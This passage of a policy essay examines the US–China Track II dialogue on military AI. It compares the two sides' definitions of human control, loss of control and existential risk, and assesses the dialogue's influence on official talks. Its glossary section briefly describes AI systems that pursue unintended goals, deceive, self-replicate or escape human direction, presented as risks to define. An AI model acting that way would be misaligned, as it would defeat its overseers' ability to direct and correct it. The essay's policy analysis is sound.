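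The Pentagon uses a different phrase in Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would put similar words into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Requiring "judgment" seems less demanding than requiring "control", because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon, even if nobody can influence it afterwards.

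The Chinese group says that meaningful human control is "not an official military term" and that scholars invented it. The Chinese heading for the term means something closer to "purposeful human control". The group understands the term to mean that humans should confirm a weapon's choices at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it locks on and before it strikes.

The Chinese definition of this term is stricter. Suppose a well-trained operator launches the radar-hunting munition into an area where she knows there are enemy radars and no civilians. She has made an informed decision, has good reason to think the attack is lawful and is using a tested weapon. Her launch could satisfy the American definition even if the munition then selects the particular radar itself, but it would not satisfy the Chinese one, because nobody confirmed the target before the strike.

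So the same munition falls outside China's proposed ban but fails the Chinese group's test of human control. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because the ban is the Chinese government's position, while the definition of human control is only the group's reading of an academic idea. If an American negotiator quoted the stricter text to Beijing, Chinese officials would probably reply that it is unofficial.

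The Chinese list's entry for "chain of decision" describes an AI system that identifies a target and then confirms that it is lawful under the laws of war. People supervise the system, and a later step reviews its decision. Under the same heading, the American list mostly uses terms from the military's existing targeting procedures, which do not mention AI. The Chinese group may have been describing a future system rather than recommending one. But its entry has software make a legal judgment that many people would want a human to make, and the final human check would have to be more than a formality to make up for that.

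### Loss of control

The two sides' definitions of "loss of control" look similar at first. The American list defines it as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include misalignment, in which the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a capacity for deception, self-improvement or self-replication.

The Chinese definition comes from *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a Tsinghua CISS report by Li Qiang, the military lawyer in the terminology group. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and built one from the ordinary meaning of "control" and from official and technical documents. In his definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

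The first half of Li's definition makes it much broader than the American one. In the Chinese text, a system is out of control if it departs from its intended goals, while the American text also requires that people can no longer direct or oversee it. Three hypothetical cases illustrate the difference.

| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A drone keeps mistaking fishing boats for warships, but its operators can switch it off | Not loss of control | Loss of control |
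| Operators can watch a drone swarm on a screen but cannot redirect or recall it | Unclear | Loss of control |
| Terrorists use a chatbot to learn how to make a chemical weapon, and its developer can still shut it down | Not loss of control | Loss of control |

The first case matters most for the crisis channels that members of the dialogue have proposed. If the two governments promised to notify each other of every "loss of control", China might expect a message about each serious targeting error, but the United States might send one only when it could not stop the system. The American list has a separate term, "governability", for the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves, and the faulty drone is still governable by that definition.

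The second case depends on the word "or." "Unable to direct or oversee" normally means that people can do neither, but these operators can still watch. Li's text requires both oversight and intervention, so losing either is enough.

English speakers would usually call the third case misuse. Li includes it because he quotes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. His report treats this as losing control of knowledge, even if the AI system is working normally. An agreement to cooperate on "loss of control" could therefore cover terrorism for one side and not for the other.

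The definitions overlap on the most extreme danger. The Chinese framework describes an AI system that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The American entry also includes self-replication, but not self-awareness. Both sides would call such a system's escape from human direction a loss of control.

Li also suggests applying to AI systems two legal tests of whether a state controls an armed group. The "overall control" test is met if the state supports the group and helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The "effective control" test is harder to meet, because it requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. A military would control the radar-hunting munition under the first test because it planned the mission, but might not under the second because nobody ordered the attack on that particular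 radar. Li does not choose between the tests. They may be more useful for deciding who is responsible for an attack than whether anyone could have stopped it.

### Catastrophe, existential risk and stability

Only the American definitions of the other risk terms can be described here, because the Chinese text of those entries could not be found. CISS's web page for its March 2025 report gives the number of terms but not their definitions.

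The American list defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only temporarily. It defines an existential risk the same way, but for the whole world. The list takes both thresholds from a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith on American defence planning in the 1960s, when the Pentagon worked out how much of the Soviet population and industry its nuclear weapons needed to be able to destroy.

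Percentages make the definition precise, but they give odd results. The United States has about 340 million people, which puts the population threshold at 68 million, so an attack that killed 60 million would not meet it. In a country of 500,000 people, permanent harm to 100,000 would be enough. The list gives no minimum severity for "harm."

The definition of existential risk is further from common usage. *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, describes an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, for example through extinction. The American list's threshold is 1.6 billion people, out of a world population of about 8 billion. A pandemic that left that many permanently disabled would be appalling, but humanity could recover from it. The infrastructure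 threshold is looser still, since a cyberattack that shut down half of the world's infrastructure for a week would count as existential even if everything worked again afterwards.

This could cause confusion, because the term is already politically sensitive. In an article CISS posted in September 2025, Dong argued that American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. A Chinese reader who shares her suspicion would have trouble telling which kind of existential risk an American meant.

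Several of the remaining entries are about crises between states. One defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" in language that resembles Melanie Sisson's crisis model, though it does not cite her. The definition covers a technical failure that sets off a chain reaction governments cannot contain, at least not quickly. It also covers the use of an AI system in conditions where governments cannot tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose. In the second case, people lose control of the crisis even though the AI system may be working perfectly.

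The American list defines strategic stability as an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. Specialists often use the term more narrowly, to mean that neither side gains by striking first with nuclear weapons. For example, fear of retaliation might keep the United States and China from launching nuclear attacks on each other while one of them still saw an advantage in seizing a disputed reef. Their relationship would then be stable only in the narrower sense.

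## Has the dialogue influenced the two governments?

The main argument for Track II talks is that experts can try out ideas that governments are free to adopt or disown later. In their April 2024 commentary for Brookings, Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams had worked discreetly in part to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. Qi Haotian goes further in the June 2026 collection introduced by Xiao and colleagues. He writes that Track II dialogues on military AI have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no examples.

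The dialogue's influence on the two governments is hard to test, because officials who adopt an idea discussed there may have got it from someone else or from their own work. The best evidence would be an official saying where the idea came from. Without that, it would help to find the governments using an idea that began in the dialogue and that few others were promoting. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the 2026 talks on misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals look at first like promising cases.

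### Human control of nuclear weapons

The teams discussed nuclear weapons sooner than some members expected. Jacquelyn Schneider said at the January 2025 Brookings webinar that her first set of hypothetical cases included one on AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready to discuss it, and found that it was.

In April 2024 Hass and Kahl reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kahl told the webinar that the teams were proud the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not say the dialogue had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, the dialogue's funder, came closer to crediting the dialogue when he said that progress on human control "came from the publication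 of a common glossary". The glossaries, however, had come out less than three months before the summit.

The principle was already American policy. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. Kahl was then head of policy at the Pentagon, so the idea may well have come from the government to the dialogue rather than the reverse. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

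Accounts differ on why China agreed. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, credit "a year of grinding diplomacy" in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, traces the agreement to the official talks of May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each government favoured the restraint for its own reasons and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

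None of these accounts credits the Brookings–CISS dialogue, and no official who worked on the statement appears to have done so in public. The dialogue may still have helped in a smaller way, by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle, which gave them some reason to think Beijing might too. This is plausible because both think tanks briefed their governments, but ordinary diplomacy is enough to explain the statement.

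The members disagree about how much the statement matters. Sun Chenghao calls it "a clear red line", while Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, calls it "largely symbolic". Zheng is probably closer to the truth. Neither government is known to have given up any system or plan because of the statement, which does not cover AI that analyses warnings or recommends targets to a human decision-maker.

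### Misuse by non-state actors

The second case concerns non-state actors, such as terrorist networks and criminal gangs. In early 2026 Brookings published *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of four linked essays by members of both delegations. Kyle Chan wrote the first, building on remarks Kahl had made at a recent round, and Michael O'Hanlon, Qi and Zheng replied.

Chan lists seven dangers: cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing, biological and chemical weapons, the use of public data to choose targets, the planning of attacks, and cheap autonomous drones. He worries most about biology, where AI could help people without training to make a pathogen or to spread one, which is otherwise a major obstacle. He proposes three measures:

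- **Common safety guidelines.** Both countries' models would refuse the same dangerous requests. Otherwise a terrorist whom an American model turns away could simply try a Chinese one, a problem Chan calls "safety arbitrage".
- **Shared information about attempted misuse.** The governments would exchange examples of prompts, patterns of behaviour and, where possible, the identities of those responsible.
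- **Emergency channels.** If a criminal group attacked one country and made it look like the work of the other, officials could quickly compare what they knew.

The replies accept most of this but disagree about what would make it work. O'Hanlon doubts that technical measures will be enough, because laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than missile sites. He notes that negotiators have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks the measures will work only if the major powers stop preparing to use the same technologies against each other, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. He may be right about the politics, but his condition would delay a fairly modest project until the hardest problem in the relationship is resolved.

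Qi argues that a capable model is most dangerous when combined with other weaknesses, such as poor laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders. He therefore wants measures against specific uses and opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which could hold back poorer countries. Zheng thinks that two countries cannot solve the problem alone. The rules against nuclear proliferation worked partly because nuclear material is scarce and governments can guard it, whereas AI models are cheap and easy to copy. He would start with an agreement between China and the United States and then take it to the United Nations.

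CISS followed on 24 March with a report in Chinese, *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026). Its six essays include versions of Qi's and Zheng's. The subject had come up in Munich the month before, in CISS's separate meetings with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation.

Xiao Qian's essay in the report describes a test by the think tank RAND, in which three AI models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. She uses it to argue against treating "open or closed" as the main question about AI models. She proposes that developers test models for misuse first and release them in stages. They could freely release a model with ordinary reasoning and coding skills, but restrict one shown to be capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction. Her position is significant for a Chinese expert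 because most leading Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download and modify them.

Sun reports that terrorists' use of language models is still "scattered and experimental". His examples include a video with an AI-generated newsreader, which supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. He proposes that cloud companies check the identity of customers who train large models, and that governments bring the most capable models under multilateral export controls. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, wants a binding convention with minimum standards for the security review of open models. Qi's objection to broad limits would probably apply to Sun's and Lu's proposals, so the Chinese team does not have a single view.

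Two months after this report, Trump and Xi met in Beijing. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The dialogue's members had discussed the same subject in the preceding months and had recommended official talks on it.

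But here too, other explanations are better. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. That gave both governments an urgent reason to worry about who could obtain such systems. China's interest also predates the dialogue's essays. In his chapter of the CISS report, Li Qiang quotes a 2023 Chinese government initiative calling for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.

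Chan's aim also differs from that of Bessent, who spoke of keeping models away from dangerous groups. Chan assumes that such groups can already get powerful models and tries to limit what they can do with them. This assumption is more realistic, since a government cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

### The official talks

Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and the first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, Hass called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into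 politics and trade.

Sun views the Geneva meeting more favorably in the June 2026 collection, writing that it made AI "a standing item" in talks between the governments. But the two governments did not hold another official dialogue on AI for more than two years. Trump and Xi discussed AI only in general terms when they met in South Korea in October 2025, and CNAS found no follow-up by May 2026.

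At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina, but they took about four months to start. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" apparently means the first under that trade mechanism, since the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva.

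During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

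Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A reader unaware of Trump's usage might think the new channel was only for such systems. The governments' brief announcements do not define "incident" either, and the parallel glossaries show how differently the two sides might understand the term.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

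Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement is much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It is close to the position that Hass and Kahl reported in April 2024, that AI-enabled weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". It is also weaker in one respect, since "involved" could mean very little.

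It is unclear whether the two sides held the separate AI dialogue session they had planned for November. Relations remained tense despite the friendly summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited new American curbs on AI chips as one of the strains. Xiao Qian had warned in her September article that new restrictions just before a meeting would make progress harder. She also criticised Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda of its own.

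The new talks give some reason to doubt that the dialogue has much direct influence. The Treasury secretary is the public face of the American side, and the first session took place within trade negotiations. The dialogue's American leaders know the Pentagon and the diplomatic service much better than they know the Treasury or trade officials.

### What became of the 2024 agenda

Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Hass and Kahl proposed an agenda for the two governments in their Brookings commentary. The table compares that agenda with what the governments are known to have announced by early December 2026.

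| Proposed in April 2024 | Announced since |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of military AI, and respect for international law | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons; Bessent's account of a broader agreement in November 2026 |
| Protection of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids, from AI-enabled attacks | A channel for AI incidents, but no known pledge about infrastructure |
| Prevention of AI-assisted development and release of pathogens | Talks on keeping advanced models from non-state actors, but no known measure specific to biology |
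| Rules and channels for dealing with deepfakes and disinformation | No known commitment |

The governments have taken up parts of the first three items, but this is weak evidence of influence. By 2024 most specialists were raising these subjects, and the announcements mostly omit the measures that Hass and Kahl described in detail. The incident channel is the closest match to a specific proposal by members of the dialogue. But hotlines are a familiar idea from the Cold War, and other experts were also recommending one for AI. On the last full day of Trump's May visit, for example, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for incident reporting and crisis communication, according to aisafetychina.

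In the last and most detailed item, Hass and Kahl asked how governments could trace a deepfake, whether AI companies should label their models' output, and which channel officials should use when a fake video from one country spreads in the other. Two years later, Dong Ting wrote in the June 2026 collection that disinformation "has barely entered the conversation" between the two countries on AI, because the subject usually comes up as an accusation. This claim fits the official talks better than the Brookings–CISS dialogue, for which it is too strong. The dialogue held a session on disinformation in Venice in 2024 and included disinformation in some of Schneider's scenarios.

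Her case for giving leaders a pause before they react rests on speed. A convincing fake takes minutes to make, while experts may need days or weeks to examine it, and by then a government may have already retaliated. Dong proposes three steps:

- During a major incident, the governments would consult for a few hours before making a political response.
- They would make their technical standards compatible, so that a label showing the origin of an AI-generated image remained readable in the other country.
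- Each would publish more official records in a form that AI models can read, so that chatbots have better sources for questions about US–China relations.

The first step is the most useful, and it answers Hass and Kahl's question about channels. Labels would help with content from companies that follow the rules, but a determined propagandist can remove them or use a tool that never adds them. The third step could make matters worse, because each government would have an incentive to fill the internet with its own version of events, and the other would probably call that disinformation.

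### An effort that left no trace

In 2021 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command systems. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may not know who the intruder is, or whether they are spying or preparing an attack. Jiang (2025) says in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that Track II experts called for attention to this risk, but that US–China policy outcomes did not reflect their points.

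Jiang mentions that the two countries have very little trust in each other on cybersecurity and often accuse each other of hacking. It probably also mattered that the governments had more to lose by acting on this advice. The 2024 nuclear statement only required them to affirm something they already wanted to do. A promise to stay out of each other's nuclear networks could force them to give up valuable intelligence, and neither could easily check that the other was keeping its promise. He adds that some parts of these networks also serve civilian or conventional military purposes, so the two sides would first have to agree on what was off limits.

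The contrast suggests that governments adopt expert ideas when doing so fits existing policy and requires them to give up little. If so, the nuclear statement is weak evidence of whether the dialogue can change a government's position. Kahl's proposed pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command and communications would be a better test, because both militaries would have to give up something they value.

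### Objections and replies

Published criticism of this dialogue in particular is scarce. Hass does not name the sceptics he has met, and the most specific doubts come from people who favour such talks, including Jiang and O'Hanlon.

Edelman accepts in the Brookings podcast that the participants have no authority. He says that Track II can never claim more access than official talks, but hopes that it contributes better ideas than officials would otherwise have. Offering ideas was not enough in Geneva. The dialogue's teams had prepared their early rounds by exchanging memos, and Hass and Kahl had published an agenda for the officials, but the official delegations still arrived unprepared to discuss the same things.

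The Chinese experts do more than repeat state positions, although critics can argue otherwise. They have good reason to be careful, since CISS says in its March 2026 report that it carries out research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. But Zheng played down a statement that Xi had personally endorsed, and Xiao criticised Beijing's lack of a public agenda. In the March report, Sun suggested borrowing from an American export-licensing programme, although Beijing regularly condemns American export controls. These departures are mild and none challenges a core interest of the state, but they suggest that American participants can learn something they would not find in an official statement. The research for the ministries also gives Chinese experts a way to pass ideas back to officials.

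Talks could also become a substitute for action, or lead Americans to accommodate Beijing. Stokes and Remler answer the second concern in their CNAS article by arguing that diplomacy also lets a government deliver firm warnings, though they concede that China has a poor record of keeping agreements such as the 2015 cybersecurity deal. They are writing about official talks, and the risk is smaller in Track II talks, where participants cannot sign agreements for their governments. There is little sign that the dialogue has replaced official action. It held five numbered rounds between the Geneva talks and the resumption of official talks in September 2026, and Zheng's essay urged the governments to revive their own dialogue.

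The hardest objection to answer is that timing does not prove influence. On both nuclear weapons and non-state actors, participants discussed an idea before the presidents announced something similar, but government policy or outside events explain the announcements at least as well. Defenders can rightly reply that the lack of official credit proves little, because deniability is part of the purpose of Track II and an official who borrowed an idea would have little reason to say so. But this also makes the claim of influence almost impossible to disprove. The summaries that the think tanks sent to government departments would be better evidence, especially if officials' drafts from the following months used the same language.
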